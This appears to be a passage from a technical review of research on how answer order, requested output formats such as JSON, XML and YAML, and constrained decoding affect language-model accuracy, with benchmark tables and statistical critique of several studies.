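The trained models beat the prompted ones in 74.44% of 90 comparisons, by a mean of 8.01% in relative terms. A stricter test in the same paper repeated the training three times for each of three models, with and without the mask, and scored them on AMC 10, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Average scores were higher with the mask in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. But the masked averages are all within half a point of what the same models scored with the answer-first prompt and no training, while the unmasked averages are 0.7 to 4.3 points below it. In these nine cases, the mask mainly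 prevented training from lowering scores. The larger comparison also has a problem with its baseline, since the paper gives two different answer-first scores for Qwen3.5 9B on AMC 8, 21.12% in one table and 44.03% in another.

Researchers had already moved explanations out of the way of the answer in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A student that learns to write a rationale first has to write one every time it is used, which is slow. Hsieh, Li, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, avoided this by making the label and the rationale two separate tasks. The prefix "[label]" in front of a question asks the student for the answer and "[rationale]" asks for the reasoning, and training minimises a weighted sum:

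```
loss = loss on labels + λ × loss on rationales
```

At test time, the developer uses only the first prefix. The student model answers without reading a rationale first, but learning to write rationales has changed the weights it uses to answer. Unlike Sin and colleagues' method, this one also trains the student directly on the answers.

Later work put the rationale after the label in a single reply. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) altered the rationales used to train student models and scored only the final label, to find out when rationales help. Athina AI's *Post-Semantic-Thinking* describes a related method in which the student answers before giving its rationale. The rationale must be close in meaning to the larger model's, as measured inside the network, but can use different words. The method's developers tested it on 12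 reasoning tasks and found it effective.

### Still far below reasoning first

Sin and colleagues did not test reasoning-first prompts, because they wanted to improve answers that come without delay. They did run some of the models with hidden thinking, which likewise puts working before the answer. These are the results on AMC 12, in percent, with the proprietary models set to a low level of thinking:

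| Model | Answer-only | Answer-first | Hidden thinking, then answer-only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.06 | 5.17 | 50.92 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.12 | 9.59 | 46.49 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.30 | 20.66 | 82.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.56 | 23.99 | 57.93 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.50 | 16.61 | 79.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.88 | 24.35 | 43.76 |

The instruction to explain added 0.4 to 4.4 points here, and hidden thinking added 21 to 64. On problems like these, nearly all the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting must come from the reasoning tokens.

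Asking for an explanation after the answer also helped when thinking was turned on. The three proprietary models improved in all 27 comparisons, by 4.26 points on average, about twice their gain without thinking. However, these results don't separate the effect of the request from the effect of additional reasoning. A model asked to explain its answer afterwards may produce more reasoning tokens before answering, and those tokens could account for the extra accuracy.

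Some of the open models' gains are implausibly large. With hidden thinking, Qwen3 8B rose from 23.51% to 91.79% on AMC 8 when the prompt asked for an explanation. But it scored 75.96% on the harder AMC 10 without that request, so the low AMC 8 score more likely reflects answers that were cut off or that the software failed to find.

### Why the 2022 control found no gain

In Wei and colleagues' control, putting the working after the answer removed its benefit on maths word problems. The two studies agree on GSM8K, the test they share, where Sin and colleagues also found almost no change. Wei and colleagues designed the control to test whether an answer-first reply would recover the large gain from reasoning first, so a difference of a point or two from answer-only would not have changed the conclusion.

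Wei and colleagues also used solved examples, instead of an instruction to explain, to show the models what to write. Ye and Durrett (2022) pointed out in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* that such examples can themselves affect the answer. They compared answer-only and answer-first examples for four models on three sets of reading and inference questions. Answer-first examples gave higher scores in only five of the 12 comparisons. The largest gain was 9.1 points, for text-davinci-002 on invented puzzles about who knows whom, and the largest loss was 6.4 points, for OPT on questions that combine facts from two passages. Scores often changed by several points when Ye and Durrett used different examples, so most of the smaller differences mean little.

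Newer models did better in the quotation experiments by Elbakian and Carton. Asking for the label and then the evidence raised accuracy over answer-only examples in nine of ten comparisons, and GPT-4 went from 80.9% to 87.0% on reports of medical trials. This may mean that models trained to follow instructions benefit more from being asked to explain. But the answer-first examples appear to have included the supporting quotations, in which case the models had also seen what good evidence for each label looks like.

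## Whether requiring JSON itself lowers accuracy

To show that JSON lowers accuracy, an experiment has to change only the format. The model should reason before it answers in both conditions, both prompts should explain the task equally well, and the parser should extract answers equally reliably from both formats. The study that started the dispute, by Tam and colleagues, concluded that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more, but it fell short on all three requirements. Later researchers have tried to find out how much of that result remains after correcting the comparison.

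### The original results

Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of maths word problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins together the last letters of four names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it works out who ends up with what after a series of swaps. The classification tasks included choosing a patient's diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases (DDXPlus).

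Models can react strongly to small changes in wording, so each condition combined three descriptions of the task with three versions of the format instruction, for nine prompts. Claude 3 Haiku then read the replies and extracted the final answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent for free-form replies, for a format request that named a reasoning field and then an answer field, and for JSON mode, which the study ran on three of the models:

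| Model | Last Letter, free-form | Last Letter, JSON request | Last Letter, JSON mode | GSM8K, free-form | GSM8K, JSON request | GSM8K, JSON mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.7 | 56.7 | – | 86.5 | 23.4 | – |
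| Gemma 2 9B | 56.8 | 39.0 | – | 86.5 | 84.2 | – |

Some of these losses are very large, but the effect varies by model and task. Gemini did better on Last Letter when the prompt asked for JSON. On Shuffled Objects, four of the five models scored higher with the JSON request, and only Llama scored lower.

JSON often improved accuracy on classification tasks. On DDXPlus, every model gained 11 to 30 points when asked for JSON, and Gemini rose from 41.6% in free form to 84.9% in JSON mode. The other three classification tasks give much weaker support for a general benefit. On two of them, accuracy changed by less than three points on average. On the third, which asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, Llama fell from 65.3% to 39.5%.

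Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers. That cannot explain the gains from the JSON request, which does not restrict the answers. They also suggest that free-form replies contain distractions that lead to errors in extracting the answer. If so, part of the gain would come from extracting the diagnosis more reliably rather than from better diagnoses.

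### Answers written before their reasons

JSON mode did worst on Last Letter. Tam and colleagues traced this to the order of the fields, which JSON mode does not fix. All of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to write all four letters before working out any of them.

A score of 1.8% is about what answering first would produce in any format. In Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiments, LaMDA 137B got 0% on an easier two-word version when it answered first in plain text. Comparing free-form replies with JSON mode on this task therefore mostly means comparing reasoning first with answering first. Tam and colleagues give the count only for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Last Letter, but they blame the field order for JSON mode's large losses on reasoning tasks in general.

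Their own follow-up shows what happens when the order is fixed. They tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema constraint, which enforces the schema's field order:

| Task | Free-form | JSON request | JSON mode | JSON with schema constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 94.57 | 87.17 | 86.95 | 91.71 |
| Last Letter | 83.11 | 84.73 | 76.00 | 86.07 |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.85 | 81.46 | 76.43 | 81.77 |

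With the schema constraint, GPT-4o mini lost 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Shuffled Objects, and gained 3.0 on Last Letter. These changes are small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of up to 6.9 points in the schema condition. The schema constraint is the strictest of the three ways of getting JSON in the table, but it had the highest score of the three on every task, which contradicts the claim that stricter formats lower accuracy more.

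### Replies that software could not read

The largest loss from a JSON request has a different cause, which is that software could not read many of the replies as JSON. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.51% in free form and 86.99% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields. Its score fell to 23.44% when the prompt also specified the schema, but 60.07% of its JSON replies on this task had parsing errors.

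If the unreadable replies counted as wrong, Claude could not have scored above 39.93%, however good its arithmetic was. Suppose the readable replies had been as accurate as those without a schema:

```
expected score = (1 - 0.6007) × 86.99% = 34.7%
```

Unreadable replies would then account for about 52 of the 64 points lost, leaving 11 for everything else. This estimate is rough because the questions that got readable replies may have been easier or harder than the rest. Claude shows the same pattern on DDXPlus with YAML, another notation for named fields: 86.66% of its replies had parsing errors, and it scored 6.9%. It scored 52.0% in JSON, with almost no parsing errors.

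An unreadable reply is a failure for a developer, but it is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem. Tam and colleagues found that scores in JSON and YAML rose when they had Claude repair the broken replies.

They also argue, correctly, that parsing errors can't explain all the losses. Adding the schema lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's GSM8K score from 74.70% to 49.25%, although only 0.13% of its JSON replies were unreadable. This is probably the original study's strongest evidence, but it concerns the schema more than JSON. Without a schema, asking for JSON lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 1.3 points compared with free form, and didn't lower Claude's or Gemini's. Only Llama's score fell sharply, from 75.13% to 64.67%. The study also doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first on GSM8K, so the reversed order could have lowered its score here too.

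### The reply from .txt

The company .txt, which sells structured generation, published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt went through the recorded prompts and replies for Llama 3 8B and found that the instructions differed greatly between the two conditions. On Last Letter, the free-form prompt explained how to present the reasoning and the answer. The JSON-mode prompt contained only the instruction "You must use the tool", with no description of the tool, mention of JSON or list of fields.

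Kurt also objected to using Claude as what the study called a "perfect" parser. On one set of recorded free-form replies, a strict search for the phrase the prompt had requested gave an accuracy of 0.35, and Claude's extraction gave 0.57. A handful of more flexible patterns, which Kurt wrote after looking at the replies, gave 0.61, so Claude had evidently missed some correct answers.

However, Claude's mistakes lowered the free-form score, so correcting them would weaken .txt's case by making JSON look worse in comparison. More generally, free-form scores depend heavily on how the answers are read. In a check by Tam and colleagues, Gemini scored 25.8% on GSM8K when a fixed pattern extracted the answers and 69.3% when Claude did.

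Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model with better prompts. The Last Letter prompt now described the JSON fields, with reasoning first, and included a worked example with four names. The example in the original prompt had only two. These are the accuracies:

| Task | "Unstructured" | "Structured" |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

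The differences Kurt reports are too small to support the conclusion that structured generation improves performance. On Last Letter, it raised the number of correct answers from 110 to 116 out of 150. By McNemar's test, a net gain of six is significant at the 5% level only if no question went from right to wrong (p = 0.031). If one did and seven went from wrong to right, p is 0.070.

The labels are also misleading, because the "unstructured" prompt in the Last Letter and GSM8K reruns asked for JSON too. The two columns therefore differ only in whether software enforced the format, and they cannot show how asking for JSON affects accuracy. The rebuttal does show that Llama 3 8B can do these tasks well in JSON. It got 77% on Last Letter, where the original study had reported 7.6% in JSON mode.

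Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Thinking Before Constraining* that the original prompts had problems. Two of the three task descriptions for Shuffled Objects referred to "four" options but listed seven. The worked examples for the same task came from the stereotype task and had answers such as "race".

### A loss that better prompts did not remove

The developer Dylan Castillo found the rebuttal convincing but wondered whether it held beyond one model. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) first repeated the Llama experiment with a genuinely free-form prompt, which asked for reasoning followed by a line beginning "ANSWER:". Llama no longer showed the large losses reported in the original study. It scored 79.98% in free form and 79.45% in JSON on GSM8K, 74.00% and 78.00% on Last Letter, and 42.68% and 43.90% on Shuffled Objects.

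GPT-4o mini gave a different result. Castillo tested it with no worked examples and with three, and got JSON from it in three ways (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Worked examples | Free-form | Function call | JSON mode | JSON with schema constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0 | 94.31 | 92.12 | 93.33 | 93.48 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 93.86 | 92.72 | 93.25 | 92.95 |
| Last Letter | 0 | 87.33 | 88.00 | 90.00 | 87.33 |
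| Last Letter | 3 | 92.00 | 94.67 | 90.00 | 93.33 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 95.12 | 79.67 | 81.71 | 89.84 |
| Shuffled Objects | 3 | 92.68 | 69.51 | 62.60 | 65.85 |

On GSM8K and Last Letter, the format made little difference. On Shuffled Objects, all three kinds of JSON did worse than free form. The schema constraint lowered accuracy by 5.3 points without examples and 26.8 points with them, and further changes to the prompts did not eliminate the difference.

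Even the smaller of these losses is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages fit a test of 246 questions, on which GPT-4o mini made 12 mistakes in free form and 25 with the schema constraint. Castillo does not report how many questions the model got wrong both times. If there were none, which is the least favourable case for finding an effect, the schema turned 25 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. McNemar's test then gives a p of 0.047, and any overlap would make it smaller.

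Parsing errors can't explain the result, because JSON mode and the schema constraint produced none on this task. Poor prompts don't seem to be the cause either. Castillo's experiment used better prompts than the original study, and GPT-4o mini's free-form score rose from 82.85% to 95.12%, while its schema score rose less, from 81.77% to 89.84%. The loss from using the schema therefore grew from about 1 percentage point to about 5.

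The worked examples lowered the free-form score by 2.4 points and the schema score by 24, but these results don't explain why the schema score fell so much more. In *Capacity, Not Format*, which also controls for prompt length, Fan (2026) also found a loss with JSON. GPT-4o mini lost 24 points on 100 puzzles of this type when it had to fill in a much longer JSON schema.

### Five causal structures

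By then, aggregate scores had shown gains, losses and no change. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question with causal inference, a set of methods for working out which variables affect which others. They published the work at a conference in March 2026.

The study considers three variables: the instruction, the output format and whether the answer is right. The instruction gave the model a persona, so it solved each problem in a standard role, such as a maths teacher, and then as a chef, a detective, a judge and an artist. The format was free text, JSON, XML or YAML. The prompts for all four formats asked for reasoning and then an answer, in nearly the same words, which removes two of the main faults in the original comparison.

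There are five candidate structures, in which an arrow means "affects":

```
Collider without m-bias:   instruction → answer ← format
Collider with m-bias:      the same arrows, but instruction and format are also
                           associated among answers that are equally correct
Instruction only:          instruction → answer
Format only:               format → answer
Independence:              no arrows
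```

A collider is a variable that two others affect. The two collider structures and "format only" all count as cases where JSON matters.

Three assumptions reduce the possibilities to these five: no other variable matters, because the experimenters hold everything else fixed; the format does not depend on the instruction; and the answer cannot affect either one, because both come before it. These assumptions are reasonable when the researchers choose both the persona and the format. They also reduce each arrow to a significance test, so the causal vocabulary adds less than it may seem to.

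Yuan and colleagues tested for an arrow from format by comparing free text with JSON using McNemar's test, once for each persona. They combined the five p-values with a method that accounts for all the personas answering the same questions. To test for an arrow from the instruction, they used Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. If both arrows were significant, they used a regression to choose between the two collider structures.

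They ran this analysis on GPT-4o with eight datasets and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are really 24 combinations of a dataset and a format, each counted at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. A format effect appeared in three of the 24:

| Dataset | Format | Free-form accuracy | Structured accuracy | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shuffled Objects | JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.030 |
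| Last Letter | YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.039 |
| Code compilation (XCodeEval) | YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.051 |

One of the three is a gain. Testing 24 combinations at the 0.1 threshold would produce 2.4 significant results on average even if the format never mattered, so these results are weak evidence that it mattered for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.1, a later model, was less stable. Its accuracy on Shuffled Objects fell from 98.5% to 85.9% when the prompt asked for JSON (p < 0.0005). OpenAI's o3, which uses hidden thinking, showed no format effect in any of its nine combinations of dataset and format, and it scored 100% on Shuffled Objects in all three structured formats. This would be expected if o3 works out the swaps before it begins the JSON. However, Yuan and colleagues tested o3 on only three datasets, so the evidence that it is more resilient comes mainly from the one task on which GPT-4.1 lost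 accuracy.

Among small models, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 60.3% in JSON, counting only questions with readable replies. For Phi-3.5-mini, the result depended on how the researchers treated unreadable replies. When they left those questions out, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.9%, which was not significant. When they counted the unreadable replies as wrong, it fell from 87.9% to 71.1%, which was highly significant. The original study's result for Claude 3 Haiku had the same ambiguity.

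### Could the samples have shown a moderate loss?

"No causal effect" in this study means that a p-value was above a threshold, which can happen with a small sample even when the effect is real. For instance, JSON raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of only 40 questions about mobile networks from 25% to 33%. An eight-point change would matter to most developers, but p was 0.179, so the study classified the result as independence.

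Samples this small limit what McNemar's test can detect. Even if every flip goes the same way, it takes six to reach a p below 0.05. That is 15% of 40 questions, 4% of the 150 in Last Letter and 3% of the 200 in GSM8K, Shuffled Objects or XCodeEval. Flips in the other direction increase the number required. If JSON corrected 10 of 200 answers, it would have to spoil 23 others for the loss to be significant, a net change of 6.5 points. Pooling the five personas makes the test more sensitive, but less so than using five times as many questions, because the personas share the same questions.

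The YAML result on XCodeEval indicates how sensitive the pooled test is. A loss of four points on 200 questions gave a p-value of 0.051. If the true loss were that large, about half of all repetitions of the experiment would give a p-value above 0.05.

Two datasets, both about credit decisions, are much larger, with 1,782 items each. But GPT-4o did no better than guessing on one of them, where it got 48% of yes/no questions right, or on the mobile network questions, where it got 25% right with four options to choose from. A required format can't do much harm to its reasoning on these questions.

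The results of Lee and colleagues for six open models have a similar problem. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, five of the six models lost an average of between 4.7 and 14.8 points when they had to use JSON. Yet across all formats, only 7 of the 48 comparisons on GPQA were statistically significant, compared with 41 of 48 on a set of 500 maths problems.

The study by Yuan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a well-matched JSON request does not lower GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 or 30 points on these tasks, but it can't rule out losses of three to five points on most of them.

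### What survives of the original claim

The claim that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability in general has not held up. The largest drops reported in its support came from answers written before the reasoning, prompts that left out the format, and replies that software could not parse. With matched prompts, Llama 3 8B showed no notable loss of accuracy on the three tasks in the original study. The study's own figures for GPT-4o mini contradict the claim that stricter formats lower accuracy more.

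Some models do lose accuracy on some reasoning tasks when they have to reason inside a structured format, even if the prompt is reasonable and the reply readable. The clearest case is Shuffled Objects, where GPT-4o mini lost accuracy in two independent studies and GPT-4.1 did in a third.

The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that this loss of accuracy is common among open models. Of their 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and four a significant gain. Chance alone would have produced about seven significant results, split evenly between losses and gains. Parsing errors are an unlikely cause, because they searched unreadable replies for the answer and had a language model judge the maths answers. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) showed almost no loss, or a gain, when the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. Researchers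 still disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the request, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger loss from enforcement.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the prompt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used Last Letter again to test six newer Qwen models. They compared reasoning inside JSON with two-pass generation, in which a larger model extracted the answer from free-form reasoning. Four models did worse in JSON, by 10 to 16 points, and two did better, by 6 and 9. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 77% in JSON and 86.8% with two passes, but its JSON scores had a standard deviation of 27 points across three wordings of the task. Testing only one of those wordings could have shown a large loss or none.

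## Whether the loss comes from the request or from the decoder

Developers who need JSON usually ask for it in the prompt and also turn on constrained decoding. Either step could lower accuracy. A better decoding method could repair a loss caused by the constraint, but it won't help much if the loss comes from the request.

### How masking distorts an answer

A mask can reverse a model's preferred answer because it doesn't account for how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid reply. Suppose a format allows only "quite safe" and "not safe", and each word is one token. Without a mask, a model starts with "quite" 40% of the time and "not" 60% of the time. It follows "quite" with "safe" in 90% of cases, but it follows "not" with "safe" in only 10%, because it usually writes "not sure". Overall, it writes "quite safe" 36% of the time and "not safe" 6% of the time. With the mask, "safe"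 has to follow either first word, so the model writes "quite safe" 40% of the time and "not safe" 60% of the time.

| Reply | No mask | No mask, valid replies only | With the mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "quite safe" | 36% | 86% | 40% |
| "not safe" | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| anything else | 58% | – | – |

The mask allows both opening words, so the model still starts with "quite" 40% of the time and "not" 60% of the time. After "not", the mask blocks "sure" and forces "safe". "Not safe" therefore becomes the more common verdict, even though six out of seven valid replies that the model writes without the mask are "quite safe".

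Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to sample replies in the proportions of the middle column. This requires multiplying each token's probability by c(v), the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid reply without help:

```
p_aligned(v) = p(v) × c(v) / (sum of p(w) × c(w) over all tokens w)
```

In the example, c is 0.9 for "quite" and 0.1 for "not". Ordinary masking in effect treats any c above zero as 1.

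The distortion can be large in practice. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a constraint. They then imposed a format that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0 the mask allowed only more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler version of this case. If a model assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings, masking still produces 00000 half the time.

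Park and colleagues estimate c by repeated sampling. After each reply, their algorithm records how much probability the model placed on forbidden tokens while generating it, and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. The estimates converge on the right values, but sometimes very slowly. On some programming problems, 2,000 samples brought little improvement. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), other methods reach the same target by using Markov chain Monte Carlo to refine valid text step by step.

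Correcting the distortion does not reliably give better answers. On one string-manipulation problem, 1,588 of 2,000 samples were correct with the corrected method, compared with 12 with masking. On another, 69 were correct with the corrected method and 363 with masking. Park and colleagues report no strong effect on solving tasks overall. Their method brings the output closer to the model's probabilities, which helps only if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

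A mask can also do harm when it leaves no choice at all. JSON must begin with an opening brace or bracket, so the mask forces one however unlikely it was, and the model has to continue from a text it would rarely have written. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the distortion at each step by the total probability of the allowed tokens:

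```
distortion = log(1 / total probability of the allowed tokens)
```

The distortion is 0.1 when the allowed tokens have 90% of the probability and 4.6 when they have 1%. Reddy and colleagues call the sum over a whole reply the projection tax.

They illustrate it with the equation 3(2x - 1) = 81. Under the constraint, the model answered 27, the value of 2x - 1, but it correctly answered 14 when it first wrote a free draft. The format had only an "answer" field, so the model could write out its working only in the draft. The example therefore shows the effect of order at least as much as the effect of masking.

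### Keeping the prompt and switching the constraint

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the request from that of the decoder. They gave a model the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, and compared both results with a free-form reply. The prompts included a formal description of the format, two worked examples, or both. The published grammars for XML, Markdown and LaTeX all put the reasoning before the answer, so answering first can't explain the losses in those formats.

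They tested ten models on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), the GPQA science questions, 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and 500 writing tasks. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents. The six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, showed 72 significant losses on the three reasoning tasks: 40 in maths, 26 in the logic puzzles and six in science.

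To find the source, Lee and colleagues took the prompt with both the description and the examples, which gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, it was already there with the request alone. The constraint played a part in 15, and in only three was it the sole cause. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the constraint by a further 1.6. (Averaging the paper's full results gives a larger loss from the request, about 4.7 points, and the same 1.6 for the constraint.)

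The counts make the decoder look less important than the averages do. By the averages, it accounts for between a quarter and a third of the loss. Its share is larger still for maths in JSON, the combination closest to the original dispute. This table gives the free-form score in percent and the change in points, averaged over the three kinds of prompt:

| Model | Free-form | JSON request | JSON request and constraint |
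|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4 | -6.8 | -12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | -9.1 | -15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | -4.7 | -3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5 | -6.3 | -9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | -11.9 | -22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | -1.0 | -0.9 |

For both Qwen models and SmolLM3, constraining the decoder added nearly as much loss as the format request had caused. It added no loss for OLMo 3.1 32B or Nemotron.

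Two other results suggest that the loss comes from the request. Across the open models, constraining the decoder raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free form. Failure to follow the format therefore did not cause the wrong answers.

Models did worse on the writing tasks even without constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX and had GPT-5.2 judge the results. Scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points on a 100-point scale. The markup itself might have lowered the scores, so the researchers also removed it and had the remaining prose judged separately. This barely changed most scores. Qwen3 8B was a partial exception, with a loss of 13.7 points for the document and 10.1 for the prose.

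### An experiment with the opposite result

Reddy and colleagues made the same split on MATH-500 and blamed the decoder. They tested six older models, with a JSON format that lists the steps before the answer. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Plain prompt | JSON request | JSON request and constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
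| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

The request cost 0.2 to 5.2 points, much as in the other study. The constraint cost a further 9 to 28.

Part of the disagreement may come from models that did not follow the request. Qwen2.5 7B got 71.2% of the answers right when the prompt asked for JSON, but in the paper's main results, only 40.4% of its replies to a JSON prompt were both right and valid. A model that often breaks the format may avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes from following it. That loss then appears only when the decoder enforces the format, so in the comparison all of it looks like an effect of the decoder.

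Scoring may also account for some of the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with ordinary answer-matching software, which missed correct answers more often in structured replies. For example, it rejected "10%" where the reference answer was 10. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. Reddy and colleagues do not describe a similar check, but one of their results suggests a similar problem. When they had models convert a free draft to JSON under the constraint, between 16% and 27% of the correct drafts led to a final answer that was counted as wrong, which is a high failure rate for a task that should mostly be copying.

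These problems are unlikely to explain a loss of 28 points. The decoder probably harms some models more than others, as the results for Qwen3 and SmolLM3 in JSON also suggest.

### Recent closed models

GPT-5.4 nano shows the clearest harm from the decoder. Its maths score fell by 2.7 points when the prompt specified XML and by 59.4 points when constrained decoding enforced it. Enforcing LaTeX lowered the score by 28.7 points and enforcing Markdown lowered it by 8.9, while enforcing JSON raised it by 2.2.

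The constrained replies were less than half as long, and many had a placeholder where the answer should be, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the constraint on and one of the XML prompts, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

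With a format request alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained an average of 1.2 points across the reasoning tasks, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points with the request alone and 8.0 with the constraint. The newer models may have done better because they were trained specifically in structured output or because they are more capable. Lee and colleagues could not tell which, because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

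Much of the average gain comes from the logic puzzles, where asking for a format in the prompt raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 7 to 14 points and Grok's by 1 to 12. For each model, Lee and colleagues checked 100 puzzles that went from wrong to right when the prompt asked for a format. Most of the free-form replies had reached the wrong conclusion, so the gain did not come only from reading the answers more reliably. Lee and colleagues think the template helped the models work through the clues in order.

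Some open models also gained on the puzzles, but because a required reasoning field corrected faults in their free-form replies. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the puzzles with only a guess, which the reasoning field prevented. When those replies were left out, three of its four gains disappeared. Nemotron's free-form replies often opened with a table of the solution, which it filled in before working through the clues. JSON's reasoning field made it go through the clues first.

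### Shorter and longer replies

A format request may lower accuracy by changing how much reasoning the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of replies, each with a free-form and a structured reply to the same question. The structured reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

They then sorted the pairs by the difference in length and calculated how often a correct free-form answer became wrong. The rate was lowest when the two replies were about equally long and rose above 40% when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. The curve had the same U shape for all six open models, with or without the constraint.

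A much shorter reply contains fewer intermediate results for the model to build on, which would explain the left side of the curve. The harm from extra length is harder to explain. One possibility is that reply length varies most on difficult questions, where a correct answer is also most likely to change on a second attempt. The experiment did not control length, so it cannot rule this out.

It also does not measure ordinary noise, because the models answered each question only once under each condition, at a temperature of 1. Of the correct free-form answers, 24.1% became wrong when the format was only requested and 25.9% when it was also enforced by the constraint. Collecting two free-form replies to each question would have shown how many of these changes were unrelated to the format.

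### Reasoning before the format applies

If accuracy drops because the model reasons and formats in the same text, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tested two ways to do this, two-pass generation and hidden thinking. Two-pass generation improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Hidden thinking improved it in 43 and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

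Hidden thinking helps with difficult questions in any format, so the gain of 9.2 points overstates how much of the format tax it removes. The fairer comparison is with free-form replies that also follow hidden thinking. This table shows the change in maths accuracy from the matching free-form baseline, in points, averaged over the four formats:

| Model | One pass | Two passes | One pass after hidden thinking |
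|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | -7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | -8 | -1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | -5 | +3 | -2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | -7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | -10 | 0 | -3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | -6 | +1 | 0 |

Both methods remove most of the loss. The format request also had little influence on the models' hidden thinking. Models thought for longer on harder questions whatever the format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their hidden thinking mentioned formatting.

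Eight of the 11 losses from hidden thinking were on logic puzzles. The format may not have caused them, because OLMo 3 7B's free-form score on the puzzles also fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with hidden thinking. Long thinking may have used up the 8,192-token limit on replies. Hidden thinking did not help with writing either. Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points from writing in LaTeX without hidden thinking and 8.4 points with it, while two-pass generation cut the loss to 0.5 points.

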